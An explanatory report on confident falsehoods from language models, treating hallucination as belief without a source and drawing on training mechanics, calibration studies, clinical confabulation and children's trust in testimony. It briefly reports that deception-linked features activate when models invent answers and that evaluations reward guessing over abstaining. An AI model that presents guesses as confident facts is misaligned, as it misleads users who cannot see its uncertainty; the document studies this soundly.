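# Why language models state falsehoods with confidence: hallucination as belief without a source

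## What happens when a language model states a confident falsehood?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek use language models to write their answers. Language models sometimes state false things in the same confident tone as true ones. This is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for statements that are plausible but false. Researchers dispute whether a term for faulty perception suits these errors.

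In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. They told it to reply with a day and a month, and only if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Those dates were all different, so at most one could have been right, and the model was probably not repeating a single wrong date from a web page. It was also allowed not to answer. Following an answer from the beginning helps show where the dates came from.

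### From training text to an answer

Developers build a model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model works through a very large body of writing and learns to predict each next piece of it. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

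p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Nothing in the formula refers to truth. As OpenAI points out, the training texts don't label statements as true or false, and the model gets only examples of fluent language. It is trained to predict the text of a hoax in the same way as the text of a birth notice.

Training stores facts in a model's weights because they improve its predictions. A model that has stored the right association will put "Budapest" after "The capital of Hungary is". Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in a small model trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model on new sentences, so it could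 not succeed by reciting its training text.

The model learned in three phases. It first picked up the general statistics, meaning which birth dates or employers occur and how often. Its performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. During the plateau, the model was forming the internal connections that link a name to the place where the weights store facts about that person. It learned which date belonged to whom only after that, so it could produce a suitable kind of answer well before it could produce the right one.

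A pretrained model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a quiz book would. Post-training teaches it to answer, using example conversations, ratings of its replies and tasks whose results a computer can check. Kalai and colleagues note that this stage also reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

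Post-training can also affect abstention, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know." OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52 percent of the time, while the older o4-mini did so only 1 percent of the time. Models can therefore abstain, and researchers have looked to the statistics of training and the way tests reward guesses to explain why DeepSeek-V3 did not abstain when asked about a birthday.

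A model's answer also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model is given before it answers, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer and any documents or search results. The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the capital they had memorised only 30 percent of the time. Ignorance explains little of this low rate, at least for models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, which could name at least 85 percent of the capitals when no false statement came first.

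Larger models gave the memorised capital more often, but the wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In one model, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial systems, so the exact figures may not apply to those. Still, the experiment shows that a model's answer can come from its weights or from the text in its prompt, and that a small change in phrasing can determine which source it uses.

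A language model produces its answer one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations for every word. Anthropic's researchers also found evidence that its model Claude plans further ahead than the next word, though it writes one token at a time. Picking a token usually involves some chance, so a model asked for the same person's birthday three times can give three different dates.

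### Why a confident tone is a poor guide

Suppose a model puts 99 percent of its probability on one date for Albert Einstein's birthday, but spreads it evenly over all 365 days for an obscure person's. In both cases the software picks a date and prints it, and the two dates look equally certain. Readers cannot see the difference in probability unless the model has also learned to express doubt in words.

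A language model gets far more practice at writing fluently than at recalling any single fact. Nearly every document in its training text follows the rules of grammar and spelling, while a person's birthday may appear once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that pretrained models have little trouble with recurring patterns such as grammar, spelling and politeness, but a lot with one-off details. A well-formed sentence is therefore evidence that the model has learned to write sentences, not that the sentence is true.

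In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly language models learn facts. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automated system check the results against scholarly databases. Bigger models did better, and almost every model did better on topics with a large literature. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The instructions asked for the same citation style in both cases, so a reader would see two equally tidy lists, with no obvious sign that one was less reliable. The study is correlational, and its count of published works is only a proxy for what was in the training text, which the researchers could not inspect.

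A reader would want the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she announced a 70 percent chance of rain. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated even when its sentences are not. The even spread of probability over 365 days is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right one time in 365, but a bare "15 June" doesn't convey that uncertainty. Later training can also make the internal probabilities less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

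### Testimony and sources

Like everyone else, Kalai does not remember being born and learned his birthday from his parents and official papers. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, which includes anything said or written that a hearer may believe because someone said it. The source of a belief is the person, document or observation it came from.

Sources let people check claims. If two relatives disagree about a birth date, a birth certificate can settle it. But someone might feel sure that a colleague's birthday is in June without recalling whether the colleague mentioned it or it was a guess after seeing a cake one summer. That person has an unsourced belief, a claim that may be true but that a speaker holds or asserts without access to any source that would show whether it deserves belief.

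Here, a model's belief is a claim that it asserts, uses in related tasks and defends when challenged. The word implies nothing about consciousness. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave fit this definition poorly, because they changed with every attempt.

### Three cases

One way to sort confident falsehoods is by where the claim came from. This cuts across the more common division in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), which separates answers that contradict the prompt from answers that conflict with the training data or the world.

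Sometimes a language model repeats a falsehood that people wrote. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers, and cited the story as its source. This falsehood came from a search, but models can also pick up falsehoods in pretraining, because large collections of text contain many mistakes.

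**Blended sources.** In other cases, the model combines true reports into a false claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in technical detail an example from Anthropic's research on Claude, which Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie here's what really happens inside ChatGPT* retells. A researcher asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist. Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper is real and Karpathy has worked on image recognition, but he didn't write it.

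A blend can also affect a single detail. One of the smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested gave nine references on political science. Eight were to the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with varying years of publication.

**No source.** In the remaining case, nobody ever supplied the fact, and the model produces a plausible detail anyway. The clearest example is again the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, who tested their model on invented people absent from its training data, so it could not have been garbling a report about them. The model favoured particular wrong values, when it should have used the general statistics to spread the probability over all the possible ones. It was less confident than it was about people in its training data, but far more confident than it had grounds to be. This overconfidence appeared at the same time as the model's knowledge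 of the people in its training data.

Everyday examples are harder to interpret. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. Probably nobody had ever written any of these as the meaning of PGGB. But the letters do have real meanings, including the Production Guild of Great Britain, so the training text may have contained an answer that the models failed to recover.

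Kalai's birthday probably also belongs with the cases of no source, but nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm this, because that would take a search of the training text for a page that gives the date. Cases of no source can also be hard to tell apart from cases of blended sources. Smith and colleagues concede that when a reference is half right, their scoring cannot always distinguish a damaged memory of a real paper from a chance resemblance to one. When Kalai and his co-authors asked ChatGPT about his doctoral dissertation, it named the right university, missed the year by one and made up the title.

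This report examines the thesis that all three cases are forms of unsourced belief. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human testimony but keeps little record of who said what, or of how well they knew it. It answers in the same tone whether the testimony behind a claim was good, bad or missing.

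## Is the mistake one of perception, memory, guesswork or belief?

The word "hallucination" describes a model's false statements as errors of perception. Other names describe them as errors of memory, as guesses, or as statements made without regard for the truth. The choice matters because each name suggests something different about what a user will get by asking again and how developers could reduce the errors.

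### How the word reached language models

By 2000, computer vision researchers were using "hallucination" for something useful, which was adding plausible pixels that the camera never recorded in order to sharpen a blurry photograph. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, follow the word from there into image captioning and object detection, where it came to mean the mistake of reporting an object that was not in the picture. In 2017 researchers complained of machine translations that were fluent but unrelated to the original sentence, and these came to count as hallucinations too.

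A translation can be checked against its original, and a summary against its article. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), summarisation researchers called anything in a summary that the article didn't support a hallucination, even if it was true. But someone who asks a chatbot who won a prize usually supplies no document, so researchers began checking answers against the facts instead, and "hallucination" came to cover almost any fluent falsehood.

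The two usages can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher who studies factual questions would mark it correct. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases up to October 2023, collected 333 definitions of AI hallucination and found no consistent meaning.

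In psychiatry, "hallucination" has a settled meaning: a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and a colleague therefore objected that AI systems have no senses, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) agree in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models lack senses, and write that a model is making something up rather than seeing something that isn't there. This seems right for the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented, since the question contained no date for the model to misread.

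The word "hallucination" fits better when a system has an input to misread. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, more often when the speech is unclear or absent. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept "hallucination" as an analogy for these errors, but prefer "confabulation" for the errors of text models. Models that describe images can make similar errors when associations learned from text override what the picture shows. Even a text model can misread an article it is given, for instance by reporting that a company beat forecasts when, according to the article, it missed them.

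### Confabulation in patients

Confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented detail, without noticing or intending to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with damage to the front of his brain, who correctly says that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He is sincere both times, and his second answer explains away the conflict between the first and his having four children.

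*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) reports a similar sequence from LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta. The model briefly described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter. When the researchers asked for a citation, it named and summarised a paper that does not exist. The researchers call this source amnesia, after the human condition of remembering information but not where it came from.

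In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman studied confabulation in patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, often in heavy drinkers. He distinguished provoked confabulations, which are brief wrong answers to direct questions, from spontaneous ones, which are confident, elaborate stories.

Spontaneous and provoked confabulations both look like attempts to fill a gap. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested that idea on 16 patients with severe amnesia in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. They classed six as spontaneous confabulators because these patients had acted on things they had made up. One woman walked out of a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although they were adults.

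The researchers asked 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" A patient who fills every gap should answer many of them. The spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 on average, the other patients 1.1 and healthy people 0.8. These differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a moderate tendency to fill gaps. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review of the later evidence, attributes some momentary confabulations to gap-filling, but not spontaneous ones.

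In a test of timing, patients looked at a series of pictures and indicated which ones had already appeared. An hour later they repeated the task with the same pictures but had to ignore the first session. The spontaneous confabulators kept "recognising" pictures they had seen only in the first session, and every one of them did worse on this measure than every other patient. They had stored the pictures but could not tell when they had seen them. Another patient, who confabulated only in memory tests, recalled false words mostly from other tests, some taken days before. In these patients, much of the false material was real memory that had lost its context.

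Most work on confabulation concerns people's own lives, whereas a chatbot's errors are mostly about the public world. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), by Kan and colleagues, is closer to the chatbot's situation because it tested general knowledge. It used a well-known kind of trick question. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", though they know it was Noah. In the original experiment, summarised in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, healthy people fell for such questions 52 percent of the time, despite a warning that some questions might be distorted.

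Kan and colleagues asked people to judge statements of this kind, and varied how close the wrong name was in meaning to the right one. All groups missed close substitutes most often, and both groups of patients had more trouble with them than healthy people did. Only the confabulators also accepted unrelated substitutes unusually often. The researchers attributed this to a failure to check what one recalls, which can happen even when the right answer is in memory.

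### Kopelman's types in a language model

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) turns Kopelman's description into three measurements. The first is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, where a narrow spread counts as confident delivery. The second is how much elaboration surrounds the answer. The third is the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence, which the paper treats as a sign of failed self-monitoring.

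The study applied these measurements to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with and without the model writing out its reasoning first. Without reasoning, the model refused 69 percent of the questions and got 3 percent right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17 percent right, but confabulated on 66 percent (29 percent in the "spontaneous" style and 37 percent in the "provoked" one). On 50 hand-labelled answers, the automatic labels agreed well with the human ones (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

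An accuracy score would show only the improvement from 3 to 17 percent, not the change from refusing to inventing. The clinical labels are less convincing. Every answer in the experiment was a reply to a question, so all of the confabulations were provoked in the ordinary sense. Schnider and colleagues had already warned that elaborate or grandiose content is an arbitrary mark of spontaneous confabulation, so they looked at whether patients acted on their stories. The new measurements capture a style of answering in one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

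### Guesses and bullshit

Scott Alexander thinks the errors are much more ordinary. His Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) compares a model to a pupil in an exam. Alexander used to guess on multiple-choice questions, but if he didn't know who had negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico, shame stopped him from writing "John Smith", even though a common name has a tiny chance of being right. "AIs have no shame", he writes, and training has rewarded their right guesses without punishing their wrong ones.

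He first called the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations" because researchers had found that features linked to deception become active when a model makes things up, but friends talked him out of the title. The model has no better answer to withhold, so it is giving its real best guess, though it also represents that guess as probably wrong.

Alexander's claim that training does not punish wrong guesses is mistaken about pretraining, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. The usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with no information about a birthday does best to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, for an average penalty of log 365, or about 5.9. Putting half the probability on one date raises the average to about 6.6, so pretraining discourages confident guesses made without information. Alexander's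 claim applies better to later tests that count only right answers, where, as Kalai and colleagues note, a blank always scores zero but a wild guess might be right.

Human brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person is equally sure of both. So a signal inside a model may distinguish invented answers from remembered ones without amounting to knowledge that the answer is a guess.

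Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that a chatbot's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) makes a similar comparison but argues that a human bullshitter could choose to speak truthfully, while a language model has no concept of truth to disregard. The model's indifference comes from being trained to produce plausible text. This explains well why true and false answers sound alike, since the same process produces both.

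A process can respond to the facts without having a concept of truth. Pretraining stores facts because they improve predictions, and it left GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Pretraining follows the facts only as far as its training texts do, as a defender of the bullshit account could reply. But the same is true of a person who learned geography entirely from books, and nobody would call her answers bullshit for that reason.

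### Which description fits which case?

Models learn some falsehoods from people, such as the myth that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. *Language Without Propositions* cites evidence that this myth is much more common in print than the correction. A model that repeats it isn't guessing, because it has plenty of testimony for the claim. Nor is it confabulating. De Boer and colleagues call a model that repeats errors in its training data misinformed. Bernecker (2017), *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, says a confabulated memory lacks the right causal history because it does not depend on anything the person took in earlier. The myth doesn't fit that definition, since it comes from what the model took in.

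The myth is a good example of belief without a source. The model learned a claim that many people made, and has no record of how few of them had grounds for it. The April Fool's story about bees that power computers is a weaker example, because Google's summary cited the page it came from. The system had a source and wrongly treated it as reliable.

The description also fits errors that blend sources, as when Claude credited a real paper to the wrong computer scientist. The title and the scientist's name both came from things people had written, and a record of who wrote what would have exposed the error. The patients who mixed up two sessions of pictures made much the same mistake, so "confabulation" fits here too. We would need separate tests to find out whether the model also believes such a claim.

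When a model was never given the fact, "belief" is often the wrong word for its answer, as it was for DeepSeek-V3's changing birthdays. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Alexander's word "guess" describes these unsourced assertions better. Some invented answers are more consistent, though. The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained tended to give particular wrong values for people who weren't in its training data. A model's willingness to defend an answer doesn't settle whether it believes the answer either, because the defence may be newly invented, as Henry's adopted children and LLaMA's paper were.

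### What happens when someone asks again

| Description | Expected result of asking again | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The right answer, if the image or document is clearer | Check the output against the input |
| Confabulation | The same story, or a new one to protect it | Add a checking step and outside records |
| Guess | Different answers, unless one guess is much likelier than the rest | Make a wrong answer cost more than a blank |
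| Bullshit | Whatever suits the wording of the question | Check from outside, or build models that represent truth |
| Unsourced belief | The same answer each time | Keep or supply the source |

Researchers have used repeated questioning to sort errors, but they disagree about the names. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and colleagues (2024), reserves "confabulation" for arbitrary wrong answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. Its example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word for almost the opposite, an error where no rewording of the question brings out the right answer or an admission of doubt. If some rewording brings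 out the right answer, as presumably with sotorasib, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the Moses question.

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with up to 30 paraphrases each. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62 percent were semantic illusions and 36 percent were confabulations. The models never answered the remaining 2 percent correctly, but at least one response to each expressed doubt.

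Asking again is less useful than the 62 percent share makes it sound. For a typical question in that group, only 17 percent of the paraphrases got the right answer from Gemma, and 13 percent from Llama. The user would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Some of the successes may be luck, since a model that guessed a birthday at random for each of 30 paraphrases would be right at least once about 8 percent of the time.

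Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of confabulations from 36 to 4 percent, with expressions of doubt replacing nearly all of the rest. This is what we would expect if the model had been guessing, since a guesser can stop when told that it doesn't have to answer. But a single "I don't know" was enough to move a question out of the confabulation group, so a model that gave that reply to every question would have produced the same shift.

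The researchers also compared 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the confabulations they detected, while those that used only the model or its answers corrected almost none. This fits the idea that these answers lack a source, although the low rate also shows that the added material often failed to supply the missing fact.

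The test by Kim and colleagues cannot distinguish a myth the model has learned from a date it has made up, because the model may never give the correct answer in either case. Telling them apart requires checking whether the wrong answers agree. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person is guessing, but the same answer three times could be a fact, a widely repeated myth or a guess that the model happens to produce often.

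## How do children decide whom to believe?

Young children, like language models, depend heavily on testimony. They can't find out for themselves that the Earth is round, that germs exist or what the brain does. But a child usually hears such things from a particular person, whose mistakes she can notice and remember. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested how much children consider those mistakes when deciding whom to believe.

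### Two informants and an unfamiliar object

In the standard experiment, two people, called informants, give a child conflicting names for the same things. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed films to 41 children aged three and four. In each film, a man put an object on a table between two women and asked each of them to name it. The first four objects were familiar. For example, when he put down a brush, one woman called it a brush and the other called it a plate.

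The next four objects were things few children could name, such as part of a toilet cistern, and the women gave them invented names such as "fep" and "riff". The experimenter asked the child before each clip which woman they would like to ask about the object, and after it which name was right. The child had never heard either name, so the women's earlier answers were the only useful evidence. A child who ignored those answers would choose the more accurate woman about half the time.

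The researchers varied how many of the familiar objects each woman named correctly. The table gives the share of new names that children accepted from the more accurate woman.

| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

Psychologists call this pattern selective trust, believing some informants more than others because of their accuracy, knowledge or other signs of reliability. The younger children showed it only modestly. Even in the easiest film, they took a third of the new names from a woman who had called a brush a plate.

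The three-year-olds did no better than chance when one woman had named three objects correctly and the other none. Pasquini and colleagues think that three-year-olds avoid anyone who has made a mistake, and so have no way to choose when both women have made one. Some children objected that both women were "not very good" at answering.

Four-year-olds chose well in all three films. They might have compared how often each woman was wrong, or followed two simpler rules, trusting someone who is always right and distrusting someone who is always wrong. A second experiment, with 57 other children, paired a woman who named three of the four objects correctly with one who named only one correctly, so neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still accepted more new names from the more accurate woman, although they showed no preference for asking her beforehand. Three-year-olds' choices were again close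 to chance. The four-year-olds therefore seem to have compared how often each woman was wrong, but over only four objects.

Earlier studies had disagreed about three-year-olds. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) found that both three- and four-year-olds trusted selectively if they could consistently say which informant had been right. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three experiments with 119 children and found that only the four-year-olds favoured an accurate speaker over an inaccurate one. But children of both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing.

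Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds don't yet understand false beliefs, and so cannot make sense of someone who sincerely calls a brush a plate. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with a crayon box that contained birthday candles, asking children what a friend who had never looked inside would expect to find. When one woman was always right and another always wrong, the 18 children who got every such question wrong still averaged 7 out of 10 for trusting the accurate woman, compared with 5 expected by chance. A child can apparently avoid an unreliable speaker without understanding how the speaker came to be mistaken.

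The three-year-olds may have done better in this study because the informants were easier to tell apart. The experimenter referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, the women kept the same seats, and the films showed four familiar objects instead of the three in the earlier experiment. The researchers made all three changes at once, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiments with robots have given similar results.

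### What could the speaker know?

An adult who hears a mistake may also ask why the speaker made it. Someone who misnames an object while blindfolded may be reliable once the blindfold comes off. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) reviews experiments on whether children take the reason for a mistake into account.

One study used a tunnel with a toy hidden inside. The toy was one of a pair that differed in either colour or hardness, and a player could either look at it through a window or reach in and feel it. Feeling a teddy bear, for example, doesn't reveal whether it is brown or white. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to believe a player who had used the right sense for the question. They were also more willing to trust a player whose earlier errors came from using the wrong sense than one who had looked at the toy and still named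 the wrong colour.

Children did not make the same allowance in a naming experiment. Three- and four-year-olds watched a blindfolded speaker misname several objects, and later did not excuse her, although they could explain that the blindfold had caused her errors. Nurmsoo and colleagues suggest that avoiding anyone who has been wrong may be safer, because a child remembers a wrong word long after the game. Alternatively, following two speakers at once may be so demanding that children just count errors.

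Much younger children may have some sense of what a speaker can know. In another study in the review, 94 percent of 16-month-olds supplied the correct name when an adult misnamed something she was looking at. They also looked longer than usual when she correctly named an object she couldn't see. They may have been surprised that she was right without any way of knowing, but looking time is indirect evidence for a thought that complicated.

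### Trust comes first

The two women in the naming films disagree, so a child cannot believe both. Three-year-olds are much easier to fool when only one person speaks. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) had an experimenter mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Some heard her say it was in a place that was empty, while others saw her put an arrow there. At first all of them looked in the wrong place. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard the false statement kept believing it.

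Jaswal and colleagues concluded that young children have a special bias towards believing what people say, beyond a general trust in people. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* raises the possibility that a child who has followed an unfamiliar signal to the wrong place still trusts the person but changes her mind about what the signal means. She might decide that an arrow means "not here", but a plain statement about where the sticker is would be much harder to reinterpret. If so, the children who saw the arrow may have been just as trusting as those who were told where the sticker was.

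Children may learn whom to trust by believing everyone by default and growing warier of people who make mistakes. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009) compare this account with two others, in which children build up trust in accurate speakers, or build up both trust in accurate speakers and mistrust of inaccurate ones. An experiment that pairs an accurate speaker with an inaccurate one cannot show which account is right, because all three predict that the child will choose the accurate speaker. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) cite evidence that four-year-olds, at least, assume by default that adults are reliable, and discount what an adult says when she proves less reliable.

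Children, like adults, may agree out loud with someone they privately doubt. In *The Quest for Truth* (2025), some children tested a surprising claim and found it false, yet 43 percent of them still endorsed it with one type of experimenter and 29 percent with another. Some of the trust that researchers have measured in young children may therefore be politeness.

### Claims that conflict with what a child sees or knows

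Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) found that most four-year-olds ignored even a reliable informant who contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds often defer to the speaker in such cases, but not always. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, used a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain blocks on it. An experimenter told three-year-olds which of two blocks worked better and then left the room. Without further evidence, 85 percent chose the block she had recommended. Only 15 percent chose it when a second experimenter had shown them that it failed six times out of six while the other block always worked.

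The first experimenter then returned and recommended one of two new blocks. About 80 percent of the three-year-olds who had seen evidence against her earlier advice followed the new advice. They had rejected her earlier claim without becoming noticeably warier of her. Three-year-olds in the sticker game also believed the same person's new statement in each round.

A child can also reject a claim because it doesn't fit what she already knows. Lane and Harris (2015), in *The Roles of Intuition and Informants' Expertise in Children's Epistemic Trust*, showed videos of experts on animals or artifacts (things people make) to 192 children aged three to eight. The experts described obscure animals and artifacts, some with ordinary abilities and some with abilities that would seem impossible to a child. Each child then rated whether the animal or artifact could really do what the expert said, from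 0 (very sure it can't) to 3 (very sure it can).

Children believed experts slightly more within their own field than outside it, with average ratings of 1.87 and 1.73. The content of the claim made a much bigger difference: claims about ordinary abilities averaged 2.16 and claims about strange ones 1.44. Older children were more sceptical of the strange claims, mostly because they were surer from the start that such things cannot happen. Hearing a claim from an expert raised belief by about the same amount at every age. Children therefore get better at checking claims against background knowledge as they learn more, but this check is little use for a name or a date, where one answer sounds as likely as another.

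### Confidence and calibration

Adults often show that they are unsure by hesitating, shrugging or saying they are guessing. According to Gelpí and colleagues, even two-year-olds notice such signs and are more willing to learn words from a speaker who seems certain. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014), preschoolers who heard a confident and a hesitant speaker disagree sided with the confident one on 59 percent of trials. When the confident speaker had earlier been wrong about familiar animals, this fell to about 41 percent, so past errors outweighed confidence.

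Calibration is harder to judge because it requires comparing how sure a speaker was with whether she was right. A speaker who admits she is guessing has described her own knowledge accurately, even if the guess is wrong. But if she was sure and turns out to be wrong, she overstated what she knew, which is a reason to discount her confidence next time.

Gelpí and colleagues put this reasoning into a mathematical model. An informant either knows an answer or guesses, and a guess is right half the time. If she has self-knowledge, she says "I know" almost only when she does know. If she lacks it, she says "I know" or "I'm guessing" at random. The values that best fitted adults' choices in one experiment imply that 80 percent of people have self-knowledge. If an informant says she is guessing and makes one false claim, a simplified calculation with these values puts the probability that she has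 self-knowledge at about 86 percent. If she says she knows and makes the same false claim, the probability is only 67 percent.

The researchers tested this on 101 adults, some of whom watched two informants recommend the same block for the music machine. One informant said she knew and the other said she was guessing, and both turned out to be wrong. Each informant then recommended a different new block, and this time both claimed to know. The adults favoured the informant who had earlier said she was guessing, by odds of a little over two to one.

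Four-year-olds in a similar experiment split almost evenly between an informant who had been wrong while sure and one who had been wrong after admitting to a guess. They had noticed the difference in confidence, because 72 percent of another group preferred a sure informant to a guessing one when neither had a track record, but they did not treat the confident error as worse. Other studies have found some sensitivity to calibration at four, so the age at which it appears is unsettled. The children may also have split evenly because it was hard to follow two informants and four blocks.

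Gelpí and colleagues describe a study in which five- and six-year-olds deferred to people who were sure about things nobody could know, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world. Older children deferred only to people who were sure about things somebody could know, such as the number of bones in a rabbit.

Children don't trust a speaker just for being cautious. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026) compared a character who said only things that had to be true, and so told the children nothing, with one who gave them information they couldn't check. Children preferred to learn from the informative character on some measures at four and on all of them by five. They apparently don't take avoiding errors in this way as a sign of knowledge.

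### Errors make children check more

In most of these experiments, the child chose a speaker, a name or a block. Outside the laboratory, a child with doubts can often look for more evidence. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) measured how much evidence children wanted before accepting a claim.

Sixty children aged four to six first judged 12 statements about animals in an electronic book. Half the children saw only true statements, while the others saw four that were plainly false, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes", with pictures that showed the truth. The next chapter introduced aliens called zorpies and stated that every zorpie had exactly three eyes under its glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses, and the children could remove as many pairs as they liked before deciding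 whether the statement was right.

Children who had read only true statements about animals checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, while those who had read some false ones checked 6.63. A few children in the second group raised its average by checking all 20, but the difference remained when the researchers capped each child's count at eight. All but three of the 60 children accepted the claim about zorpies, which was true, so they had not become cynical.

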